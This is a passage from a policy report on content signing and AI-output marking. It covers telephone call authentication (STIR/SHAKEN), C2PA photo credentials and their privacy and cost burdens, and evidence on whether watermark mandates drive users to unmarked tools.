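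A rough calculation shows why a browser might drop the reassuring sign for HTTPS and keep the warning for its absence. Suppose 97% of honest sites and 84% of phishing sites use HTTPS. Seeing HTTPS then multiplies the odds that a site is a phishing site by 0.84 / 0.97 ≈ 0.87, which is almost no reassurance. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.16 / 0.03 ≈ 5. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 97% is a share of page loads, not of sites.

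As its designers intended, HTTPS still protects people from eavesdropping and tampering, even when some of the sites they visit are fraudulent.

### How a carrier signs a call

Callers can often make the recipient's phone display a number that isn't their own, which is called spoofing. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) cites hiding a domestic violence shelter's number as a legitimate use. Fraudsters use spoofing to imitate banks, government agencies or local numbers.

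Congress responded in 2019 with the TRACED Act. Under it, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone services, required carriers to use a set of signing standards called STIR/SHAKEN. Large carriers had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021, and small ones had up to two more years.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, explains how carriers sign calls. The carrier where a call starts writes a short record with the caller's number, its own identity and an attestation level of A, B or C. It signs the record and sends it with the call. The recipient's carrier checks the signature with the signing carrier's public key and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

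The attestation level indicates how much the signing carrier knows:

- **A (full attestation).** The carrier knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B (partial attestation).** The carrier knows its customer but has not verified the right to use the number.
- **C (gateway attestation).** The carrier has no relationship with the caller, usually because it received the call from another network.

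The best recent figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies. These companies buy call-signing software from TransNexus, so they may not be typical, but the FCC cites TransNexus' statistics.

| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
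| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Of all calls, 3.2% were robocalls. Calls with an A attestation were half as likely as the average call to be robocalls, and calls with a C were more than twice as likely. TransNexus reports that 54.8% of calls were signed, the highest share it has recorded, although the shares for levels A, B and C add up to only 47.5%.

### Where the signatures disappear

Many calls lose their signature in transit because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. A single stretch of older equipment is enough to remove the signature. Suppose every carrier signs every call, each call passes through three connections between networks, and each connection has a 20% chance of using older equipment. Only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of calls would arrive with the original signature.

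This is why large carriers can sign most of the calls between them while the overall share stays low. TNS (2025), a company that analyses call traffic, found that 84% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed in the first half of 2025. In TransNexus's broader data, the signed share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025 before rising to its current level.

Some of the losses may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects certain companies of routing calls over older networks to "launder their identity". A carrier could then claim to have signed every call without revealing its identity to the recipient's carrier. The routing can also be innocent, since carriers often pick the cheapest route.

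Foreign calls leave another gap. If an unsigned call from abroad displays a US number, the first US carrier to receive it must sign it, but the carrier can usually give only a C because it does not know the caller. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90% of robocalls appear to start in the United States, but a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from overseas. Banks told the FCC that the distinction between domestic and foreign calls is blurry because fraudsters set up US phone companies to start the calls and then connect them to call centres abroad.

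### Robocalls with an A

The figures in the table imply that about 39% of signed robocalls carried an A:

(33.8 × 1.6) / (33.8 × 1.6 + 5.7 × 3.8 + 8.0 × 7.8) ≈ 0.39

The levels look even less reliable for the companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic. Among the ten worst, 71% of calls carried an A, the same share as among all calls with a listed level. A recipient's carrier therefore could not have identified these companies by how often they gave an A.

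The FCC cites a still higher estimate from Numeracle, a company that verifies callers, that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. That is a poor result for a mark that is supposed to indicate a verified caller. In TransNexus's data, only 25% of all calls carried an A in October 2025, when Numeracle submitted its estimate. It isn't safe to conclude from these two figures that calls with an A were more likely to be illegal, because the figures come from different samples and TransNexus's own data suggest the opposite for robocalls in general.

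Other evidence shows more clearly that carriers give an A too freely. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS found that some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, which nobody has a right to use, while smaller carriers had given one to 57%.

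One reason is that the signing carrier often lacks the information it needs. A business may get its number from one company and place its calls through another, or it may buy phone service from a reseller, in which case the carrier knows the reseller but may not know the business. The carrier should then choose a lower attestation level, but it earns money from calls and may lose a customer whose calls get blocked.

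Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters, relying on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it was entitled to use. Even if Lingo had checked properly, the signature would not have revealed that the voice was AI-generated, because it covered only the phone number.

Fraudsters can also use real numbers. TNS warned in its 2026 report about SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and send calls through them. Such a call comes from a genuine subscriber's number, so a carrier may give it an A-level attestation in good faith.

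### Did the mandate reduce robocalls?

Robocall volumes are about as high as when the mandate began. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, counted roughly 50 billion robocalls in the United States in 2021. Its count for 2025 was 52.5 billion, according to a letter from Congress's Joint Economic Committee. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) suggests little change since.

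These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders and school closure notices. Scam and telemarketing calls fell significantly over the mandate's first two years, according to *Ringing in Our Fears* (2023), a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. But the numbers rose again in 2024, and CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* reports a further rise from 2.14 billion a month that year to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025. *Ringing in Your Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) calls this a six-year high.

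The Congressional Research Service says that call volumes similarly dropped after other countermeasures, then rebounded as callers found a way around them. Volumes might have been higher without signing. The totals also don't measure how many calls displayed a false number, which is the problem signing was meant to address. They do show that a signing mandate is not enough by itself to make unwanted calls rare.

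Incomplete adoption is part of the explanation. In 2023, 38% of the phone companies that U.S. PIRG Education Fund examined had fully installed the signing system. By September 2025, according to News 12, 4,084 of 9,242 companies (44%) had done so, and nearly 3,000 had installed nothing. Each company counts equally in these shares, whether it is tiny or a national carrier, so they understate the share of calls that get signed.

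### Action against careless signers

A signature helps investigators trace a call because it names a carrier. Without one, they have to ask the recipient's carrier which company handed over the call, then ask that company the same question, and so on until they reach the source. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing system, says signatures make tracing faster.

Until recently, a call's signature could carry the wrong company's name, because a carrier could have its calls signed with another company's certificate. A rule in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) has required carriers to use their own certificates since 18 September 2025. More than 550 companies joined the system that year, most of them in the four months to the end of September, bringing the total to over 1,900.

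In the best-known penalty case for careless signing, Lingo agreed in 2024 to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. Fines often fail against less established companies. The FCC must refer cases to the Department of Justice to collect fines in court, and the department actively pursued two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In another case, the government suspended a $10 million penalty because the company could not pay.

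The FCC can cut off a carrier even if it cannot pay a fine. Phone companies must register in an FCC database, and other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that is not listed. Murray and colleagues report that the FCC shut out 1,400 violators in 2025. But some removed companies quickly register again, and others have a second registration under the name of an owner or affiliate.

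Few companies have lost the right to sign. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations, but STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among its members and withdrew the signing rights of seven. During 2025, STI-GA withdrew the rights of 198 companies over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, and later restored them for 60. The FCC complains that STI-GA has never, on its own initiative, permanently expelled a company for bad signing.

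This is a missed opportunity, because a small number of carriers seem to be responsible for most illegal calls. In calls analysed by the conferencing company ZipDX, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal ones. Removing a few dozen of the almost 11,000 companies in the FCC's database, and keeping them out, could therefore make a large difference.

The FCC has also tried to limit access to phone numbers. In December 2025, FCC (2025) extended its certification rules for internet phone companies that obtain numbers directly, because robocallers had used such companies to get around call signing. On 19 November 2026, the commission voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

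### The plan to block unsigned calls

The FCC's May 2026 proposal describes some unsigned calls as "presumptively unlawful" and would require carriers to block them. Blocking every unsigned call would be a serious mistake at present. About 45% of calls are unsigned and 3.2% of all calls are robocalls, so even if every robocall were unsigned, at least 93% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls.

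The proposal is much narrower. It covers calls that display a US number and reach a carrier directly over an internet connection from another US network, where the law already requires a signature. Calls from older equipment and public safety calls would still go through. The first US carrier to receive a foreign call could accept it unsigned but would have to sign it before passing it on. A missing signature would count against a call only where one is expected, as with a strict DMARC policy in email.

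Because the blocking rule is narrow, a dishonest carrier could evade it by sending calls through older equipment. The FCC therefore also proposes to ban carriers from deliberately choosing such a route when an internet route is available, and to require carriers in the middle of a call's path to sign calls that arrive from older networks. It acknowledges that the blocking rule could encourage bad actors to abandon internet connections altogether.

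Honest callers can also have trouble getting a good signature. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreting for calls by deaf people, says it is not eligible to sign calls itself, and it told the FCC that its carrier planned to give those calls a C rating. Its users' calls could then be blocked or labelled as spam because of how the service is set up.

### How far the precedents apply to AI-generated content

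Chrome labelled all pages without HTTPS only when at least two thirds of page loads used HTTPS, and did not plan to interrupt people by default until that share reached 95%. Signed photographs still appear on fewer than 1% of news pages, far below both levels.

Low fees alone will not make signing widespread. The smallest phone companies pay STI-GA only $450 a year, but a carrier with older equipment may have to replace it before its signatures can reach anyone. Photographers face a similar obstacle if they need a new camera. Website owners, by contrast, could usually keep their existing servers and install free software.

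Low fees also do little to keep fraudsters out, just as cheap domains do little to keep them out of email. For a company that places ten million robocalls a year, a $450 fee comes to less than a hundredth of a cent per call. A signing system therefore depends on expelling those who misuse it, which the phone system has rarely done.

The phone mandate is the closest precedent for a law that binds companies and leaves some content unsigned, although dishonest callers want an A-level attestation, whereas deceivers avoid AI disclosures. An inference provider that serves an open-weight model resembles a carrier because it has customers, handles every output and can lose its business if a regulator acts. A mark that names the provider would help a regulator find one that ignores complaints.

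The comparison does not hold for pictures that people generate on their own computers. An unsigned call still passes through a chain of phone companies, each of which can identify who passed it on. A picture made at home has no such chain, so the social platform may know only which account posted it.

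## Who pays when unsigned content is distrusted?

Distrusting unsigned content by default would fall hardest on people whose devices cannot sign, people who have good reason not to sign, and developers who cannot easily add signing to their tools. Most of this is still a prediction, because no major platform appears to penalise unsigned media. Some burdens are already visible, including AI labels on honest work and the price of phones that can sign.

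In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that Google wants to sort media into two classes, with and without verifiable proof of how it was made. They prefer this to labelling only AI content, which can make people believe whatever has no label. The human rights group WITNESS had warned about the same split in *Tomorrow’s Great Digital Divide* (2025). It feared that people would trust one journalist's picture over another's only because the first had the right tools, and that courts would dismiss evidence of abuses because it lacked cryptographic metadata.

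### Which phones can sign?

Nobody seems to publish a count of how many phones and cameras in use can sign their photos, but sales figures give a rough idea. Google's Pixel 10 signs every JPEG photo taken with its own camera app. Pixel phones of all models made up about 1.1% of global smartphone shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market research company IDC (2026).

Apple introduced a separate system, Apple Reference Image, in September 2026. It works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199 and $1,299, and owners have to choose a special camera mode. Apple did not offer the feature in China at launch (Apple, 2026). People in the EU could view Reference Images but not take them.

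Most people buy phones with a wholesale price below $600. Phones at or above that price make up 29% of the market, according to Counterpoint Research's *Premium Smartphone Share in Overall Market Hits H1 Record at 29%* (2026). Suppose all of these more expensive phones could sign photographs, which is far from true today, and people replaced a quarter of the world's phones each year. About 7% of phones in use could then sign after one year, and 29% after four. In the earlier example of a social media feed, about 79% of photographs needed a credential before half of the demoted pictures would be AI-made.

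The gap is probably widest in poorer countries. TelecomLead's *Africa Smartphone Market Grows 3% in Q1 2026* puts Samsung's share of the African market at 20% and reports strong sales of its $150–$299 Galaxy A phones. The Samsung phone known to sign, the Galaxy S25, is from a much more expensive line. Counterpoint Research's *Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the average phone price will rise 19% in 2026, to $441, with the steepest increases in emerging markets. Many people cannot afford any smartphone. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) found that 38% of the world's population has mobile broadband coverage but does not use it, and names affordability as a key reason in low- and middle-income countries.

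Software can add signing to some phones people already own. Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) reports that Google planned to extend signed video to two older generations of Pixel. Independent apps can also sign. Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions* describes a field test by election observers, who ruled out dedicated signing cameras because of their high cost and instead tested two phone apps, one of them free.

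A free app would not put all phones on equal terms, however, because an app can reach C2PA's highest security level only on phones with suitable chips and system software, as Lynch and Hanna explain. A platform that insisted on that level would reject signatures from many cheaper phones. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which proposes another way to authenticate photographs, acknowledges a similar imbalance in legal and regulatory settings, where only pictures from participating manufacturers' hardware would come with positive verification.

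### The filmmaker who left her name in the file

Witnesses to abuse may have the most to gain from signatures. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. But a signature traceable to the person who filmed can put them in danger.

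WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) explores this danger through seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

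Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She has not used AI at any point, but when she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, her name is attached to it.

The filmmaker could have protected herself by removing the record first. But if platforms distrusted unsigned content, fewer people might see or believe the clip. In 2025, WITNESS predicted this choice between safety and visibility. A newsroom can help by checking the footage privately and publishing it under its own signature, but that doesn't help witnesses who post directly to social media.

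Leaving out names does not always protect people either. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its staff's identities from footage of a conflict, but the record still shows which tool signed it. The organisation's public archive shows the same tool, and few other people in the region use it, so the footage could be traced to the organisation. Checking a record can also expose viewers, because some checkers contact an outside server that can log the viewer's IP address, the time and the file.

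Fictional scenarios can show what the technology allows, but not how often that happens. A real example shows how strongly a credential can tie a picture to a person. In *More C2PA*, Bray (2025) examined a picture whose credential named Bray as its producer. The name came from a LinkedIn account, and LinkedIn can verify its members through Clear, an identity company that requires government-issued ID.

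The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* argues that letting creators prove who they are is essential for restoring trust online. This supports offering identification as an option, but it is a poor reason to turn it on by default. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that some creators don't want to be identified, and that the C2PA standard allows redaction.

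### Can a signature be anonymous?

Redacting a name still leaves the signing certificate, and C2PA currently accepts only X.509 certificates. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that the authority that issued such a certificate can always recognise it, and that anyone can link files signed with the same one. The paper compares four ways to reduce these risks.

| Method | Can viewers link two files to one signer? | Can the issuer trace the certificate? | Does it work with C2PA today? |
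|---|---|---|---|
| Signer makes their own certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly; current checkers cannot read it |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who uses a pseudonym, but it cannot show that a photographer works for a news agency. Unlinkable signatures could show this without revealing which photographer signed. With a zero-knowledge proof, a checker could confirm that a certificate is valid and came from a trusted authority without seeing its identifying details. Paquin has built prototypes of both.

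The Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture. Google's certificate authority confirms that a request comes from a genuine phone and app without asking for a user account. Google says it does not log IP addresses that could tie a certificate to a user. The authority could still recognise a certificate, so photographers have to trust what Google says about the data it records.

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for potentially tying pictures to a device or person. Apple's own design puts the same Apple signature on every reference image, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. Apple's servers produce the finished image from the sensor's signed data, and Apple says even its own staff cannot see that data during processing. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that this guarantee depends on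 Apple's cloud.

The marking laws in the EU and California do not require anyone to name the person behind a picture. California's 2025 amendments also require large platforms to show only system provenance data, which excludes data that could reasonably be associated with a particular user.

These limits would have done little for the filmmaker, because her software added her name without any law requiring it. The unique identifier in California's mark could also lead to a user if the provider keeps account records that match it. WITNESS warns that another government could go further and make journalists register before their work can carry trusted credentials, without any change to the C2PA standard.

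### AI labels on translations and small edits

People who use AI for small tasks face a different problem, which is that their content may carry a valid signature that associates it with AI. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that a label saying only that someone used AI groups people writing in a second language and some disabled people with deceivers. A recorded message from someone who speaks through a synthetic voice could get the same label as a cloned voice in a scam.

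The same objection applies to photo editing. When a user saves an AI edit of a photograph that has no Content Credentials, Google Photos adds them. Using AI to remove a litter bin from a picture of a protest therefore creates a record of AI use, while cropping out the police does not, even though the crop may mislead viewers far more. Apple also plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most images edited with its AI tools, so the problem could affect a very large number of ordinary photographs.

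Evidence of this harm already exists. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labelled real photographs "Made with AI" after minor edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Several of the labelling experiments described earlier also found that AI labels reduced belief in true posts. Harm to people who rely on AI for translation or accessibility is plausible but less well documented.

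EU law partly addresses the objection, because Article 50(2) exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A tool that corrects spelling or brightens a photograph should therefore need no mark. Translation is harder to classify from the wording alone, because it replaces every word but is meant to preserve the meaning. California's law does not cover text, so this problem does not arise there for written translation.

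Companies can still mark more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, also watermarks translations and corrections. This is presumably simpler than deciding for every request whether the work counts as exempt assistance. Users then get a watermark on text that the exemption might have covered.

A more precise label would help in many of these cases. C2PA's records can distinguish generation from minor AI edits and list actions such as cropping and translation. A platform could show "background object removed with AI" instead of "AI". But this detail exists only in the signed record. If the record is lost and only a watermark survives, a platform may know that an AI tool was used on the picture without knowing how much the tool changed.

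### A company and a lone maintainer

A small developer has to deal with signing, detection and legal risk, even if it gives its generator away. C2PA's deployment guidance lists no prices for certificates or for its conformance programme, so the total cost is unclear. The table shows what is known about each cost.

| Item | Known price or penalty | Cheaper route | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
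| Signing certificate | No price in C2PA's guidance | Make one at no charge | Checkers show "Valid" at best, not "Trusted" |
| Conformance assessment | No price in C2PA's guidance; companies have to queue | Use the standard without joining | Buyers may ask for separate proof that it works |
| Detection | C2PA's recommended checker is free | Use another company's compatible tool | A custom watermark may need its own detector |
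| Legal risk in the EU | For small companies, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower | Follow the code of practice | Legal advice and record-keeping take time |
| Legal risk in California | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Include standard marks by default | "Technically feasible" has no definition |

The EU's maximum fine falls with a small company's turnover, but California's daily penalty does not. The penalty for a single continuing violation in California would reach $60,000 after 12 days, even for a hobby project with no income. These figures are possible penalties and do not show what anyone has paid.

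For most small projects, time may matter more than fees. Suppose reading the rules, adding the marks, testing them and writing the documentation takes 100 hours. A few employees at a company with a compliance department could finish in a week. A maintainer with five spare hours a week would need 20 weeks. If a shared software library and standard documents cut the work to 10 hours, the maintainer could finish in two weeks.

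Many parts of such shared tools already exist, including Google's free text watermark and other companies' detectors. The maintainer would then depend on outside organisations to keep them free and working.

Neither sharing tools nor buying a better certificate solves the problem of the signing key, which a maintainer cannot safely put in a public download. The maintainer could run a signing server instead, but would have to pay for it, and users' computers would have to contact it for every picture. WITNESS noted in 2025 that the C2PA standard does not work with tools that give users access to their inner workings.

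Platforms could reduce this burden by accepting AI disclosures from signers outside the trust list, since deceivers have little reason to mark their own fakes as AI-made. Somebody could still attach a false disclosure to another person's photograph to discredit it, so platforms should let the uploader object. Authenticity credentials need much stricter control because a forged one makes a fake look real.

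GitHub and its partners predicted that compulsory licence revocation would create uncertainty, but California dropped that requirement. The queue for C2PA's conformance programme is a documented burden.

### Who decides which signatures count?

Large AI providers stand to gain from distrust of unsigned content, because they can spread the cost of signing over millions of users. Established newsrooms could gain too. Paquin notes that IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers to help checkers recognise them. A freelancer or a new local outlet starts without that recognition, even if their photographs are just as reliable.

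Certificate authorities would gain customers and influence. C2PA (2025) says that any organisation running a certificate authority can join its trust list by meeting requirements that match or exceed the industry's best practices. This keeps membership open in principle and makes false certificates harder to get. But those requirements are probably too expensive for a volunteer group that wants to certify citizen journalists.

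Google makes phones that sign content, runs certificate authorities that approve signing apps, and sits on C2PA's steering committee. It has good reason to keep forgers out, since forged credentials would make its phones' signatures less useful. But a smaller phone maker may still worry about following rules that a competitor helped write.

The choice of trust list can also affect large companies. IPTC notes that legitimate signers such as Adobe and Canva may be missing from a checker's default list. A user who sees an "untrusted" result could easily blame the picture when the checker's settings caused it. Small signers are less likely to have the contacts or staff to get such a problem fixed.

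Apple has even more control over its own system. Its servers create the finished image and sign it, and Apple certifies the key inside each camera sensor. Gregory explains that Apple also runs a private AI model to look for signs of fraud in the sensor data. If pictures from one camera differ too much from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible, because a public model would be easier to attack. But a witness whose picture was revoked could find it hard to challenge the decision.

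When Nikon revoked its compromised certificates, honest photographers could no longer validly sign their photographs either. The practical harm was probably small because few platforms or newsrooms expected a signature at the time. If they had refused unsigned photographs, the revocation could have stopped those photographers from selling their work.

Political pressure could make such decisions more dangerous. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) describes another of WITNESS's scenarios, in which someone loses the chance to verify online content because the government dislikes their views. A signer removed from a trust list today might lose a badge that few people notice, but under strict default distrust they could lose most of their audience. Governments would then have a much stronger reason to pressure whoever keeps the list.

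## Do mandates push people towards tools that mark nothing?

Some people switch tools to avoid a rule, but no good evidence yet shows that marking duties have made many people switch. In August 2026, many Claude users announced they were cancelling over Anthropic's text watermark, but no published figures show a rise in cancellations. Stricter rules in other fields have had large effects. When US states made pornography sites check visitors' ages, searches for the main site that complied fell by half.

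### A thousand users of a marked tool

The displacement claim is that a marking duty causes some users of marked tools to switch to unmarked ones. Testing it requires knowing how many people left marked tools, where they went, and how many would have left without the duty.

Suppose a tool with 1,000 users starts marking its output and 50 of them leave. Forty move to tools that mark nothing, and ten switch to another tool that marks its output or stop generating content. So 80% of the people who left moved to tools that mark nothing. That share would be 96% if 48 of the 50 had done so. The other 950 users stay, and their output is now marked.

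If the tool normally loses 30 users over the same period, the duty caused only about 20 of the 50 departures. Estimating that normal loss requires a comparison group whose text isn't marked. Anthropic marks text worldwide, so Claude has no such group. OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, so researchers could compare trends in ChatGPT use there and elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

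The number of people who leave matters less if they include the deceivers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 users make pictures to deceive people, and all 20 are among the 40 who move. The tool still has 95% of its users but marks none of the deceptive pictures. The share of unmarked pictures also rises if heavy users leave. If each of the 40 makes 100 pictures a month and each of the 950 who stay makes ten, about 30% of the pictures are unmarked.

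Harmful requests can come from a fairly small group. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 requests on Civitai, a site for sharing image models where users could pay others to make a model or picture. A fifth of the requesters made about half of the requests, and requests for deepfakes of real people were even more concentrated.

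If deceivers who would have stripped the mark anyway switch from a closed service to a tool that marks nothing, few readable marks are lost. The bigger loss may be the closed service's other controls, since it can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Mandates have not displaced deceivers who already ran a local model.

### Announced and measured departures from Claude

After Anthropic announced its text watermark, many people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* quotes one who asked why someone outside the EU should have their work watermarked. It also cites a Business Insider story in which some users admitted that they did not want clients or teachers to detect AI-generated work.

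Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, has no sympathy for people upset that they can no longer cheat, but worries that others will be falsely accused of cheating for using AI reasonably, for instance to review and edit their own writing. Both groups have a reason to leave tools that mark their output, so a count of cancellations would not show how many deceivers had left.

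Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement, according to Gizmodo. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* likewise found no evidence that the watermark was causing a material loss of customers. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, and its statement covered only a few days. At that point the company planned to watermark future models, and older ones over the coming months, so many customers were reacting to a plan. Some of those who cancelled also cited an unrelated news story.

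Public data are too coarse to settle whether mandates push people towards tools that mark nothing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports that Claude's share of traffic to generative AI services rose from 2.2% to 6.02% in one month before the watermark. If 5% of Claude's traffic had disappeared, its share would still have been about 5.7%, and outsiders could not have detected the loss.

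Strong public reactions can show up in such data. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and some social media users urged people to drop ChatGPT. But download rankings count new users and don't show cancellations. No independent usage figures for Claude since August seem to be public.

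A watermark that few people know about probably drives away very few users. According to Anthropic, Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Gemini's share of traffic also rose from 6% to 25% in a year when Google appears to have already been watermarking its text. The Decoder attributes the growth largely to Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones, so it shows only that a product can grow with a little-noticed watermark, not that users accept watermarks.

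People who leave Claude may not find an unmarked tool. Anthropic says the EU's code of practice has about 190 signatories, and buying Claude through a cloud partner does not avoid the watermark. ChatGPT was an easy alternative in August because OpenAI's marking then focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It remains one outside the EU, where its text still has no watermark by default.

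An American who objects to Claude's watermark can most easily switch to another closed service that doesn't mark its text, because that requires no download or special hardware. American lawmakers could remove that option by requiring closed services to mark text, since they can compel the companies that own the models.

InfoQ reports that free programs advertised as removing marks also appeared within hours. Some users who object to marks may therefore keep using a marked tool and not be counted as having left.

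### Age checks in US states

The best measurements of displacement come from age-verification laws for pornography sites. Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites on which more than a third of the content is pornographic to verify that visitors are adults. Other states followed, and 25 had active age-verification laws by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, one of the two largest sites, complied with the laws or withdrew from the states that passed them. Its rival XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed accessible.

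In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024 to study how users responded to age-verification laws. Because interest in a website can change for other reasons, they compared searches in each state that had a law with a synthetic control, an estimate of how searches there would have developed without it. They made this estimate by statistically combining data from states without such a law to match the state's earlier trend. The gap between the actual and estimated searches is the law's apparent effect.

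The researchers looked at Louisiana first, then registered their hypotheses and method before analysing the other states. Their results stayed consistent across 3,200 estimates using different reasonable choices of data and method. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same main figures.

| Search term | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or withdrew | −51% |
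| XVideos, which did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a visitor appear to be in another state, where the site does not ask for proof of age.

The published results cannot show what share of users moved from Pornhub to XVideos. Each percentage is relative to a different starting level, so the first two figures do not mean that 94% of the lost searches moved to XVideos. For example, if Pornhub would otherwise have had 1,000 searches and XVideos 500, Pornhub would lose 510 and XVideos would gain about 240, or 47% of the loss. The real starting levels cannot be compared because the study's data put each search term on its own scale, with 100 for its busiest week.

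Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, though they tracked separate estimates of web traffic fairly closely, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. People who use a VPN may be counted in another state, which would exaggerate the fall in Pornhub searches. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first of the three months, perhaps because people only have to find a VPN once. Lang and colleagues think overall consumption probably fell, so some users may have given up instead of switching.

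The economist George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, did a similar study of searches for VPNs and free pornography, and questioned whether the laws are effective. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* objected that the study made well-known mistakes. Search data does call for some caution, since a search for a VPN does not show who made it or whether they went on to use one.

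Marking duties should cause much less displacement than these laws did, because Pornhub blocked visitors entirely in nearly all the states that followed Louisiana, so they had to go elsewhere or hide their location. But in Louisiana, people could still use the site after an age check designed to protect their anonymity, and searches for it fell in much the same way, so even a fairly mild obstacle can drive many people to a convenient alternative.

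A watermark is milder still, since it requires nothing from the user, adds no cost and, in Anthropic's design, contains nothing that identifies them. Switching to XVideos also meant only visiting another web address for a similar product, while a local generator takes time to set up and needs suitable hardware. The study is a better guide to people for whom the mark defeats the purpose of using AI, such as a freelance writer whose client has forbidden AI.

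### When model-sharing sites banned deepfake models

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The ban went further than a marking duty because it removed the models from the site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* judged that the ban would seriously harm the network of people who make sexual deepfakes.

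Users began organising on the chat service Discord to save the models before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that, of at least 50,000 deleted models, more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. A reporter found them by checking researchers' list of the deleted models against a website that the archivists had built. The models had uninformative names such as "Test model", so people needed the website to find them.

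About one in ten of the banned models had reappeared where a reporter could find them. More may have moved to private channels, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban did not affect copies already stored on users' computers. The number of models also does not show how many users followed them. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the models could meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

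Hugging Face was slow to act. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, report that some of the models stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that some or all of the content from users in its earlier investigation was gone, but most of their accounts remained.

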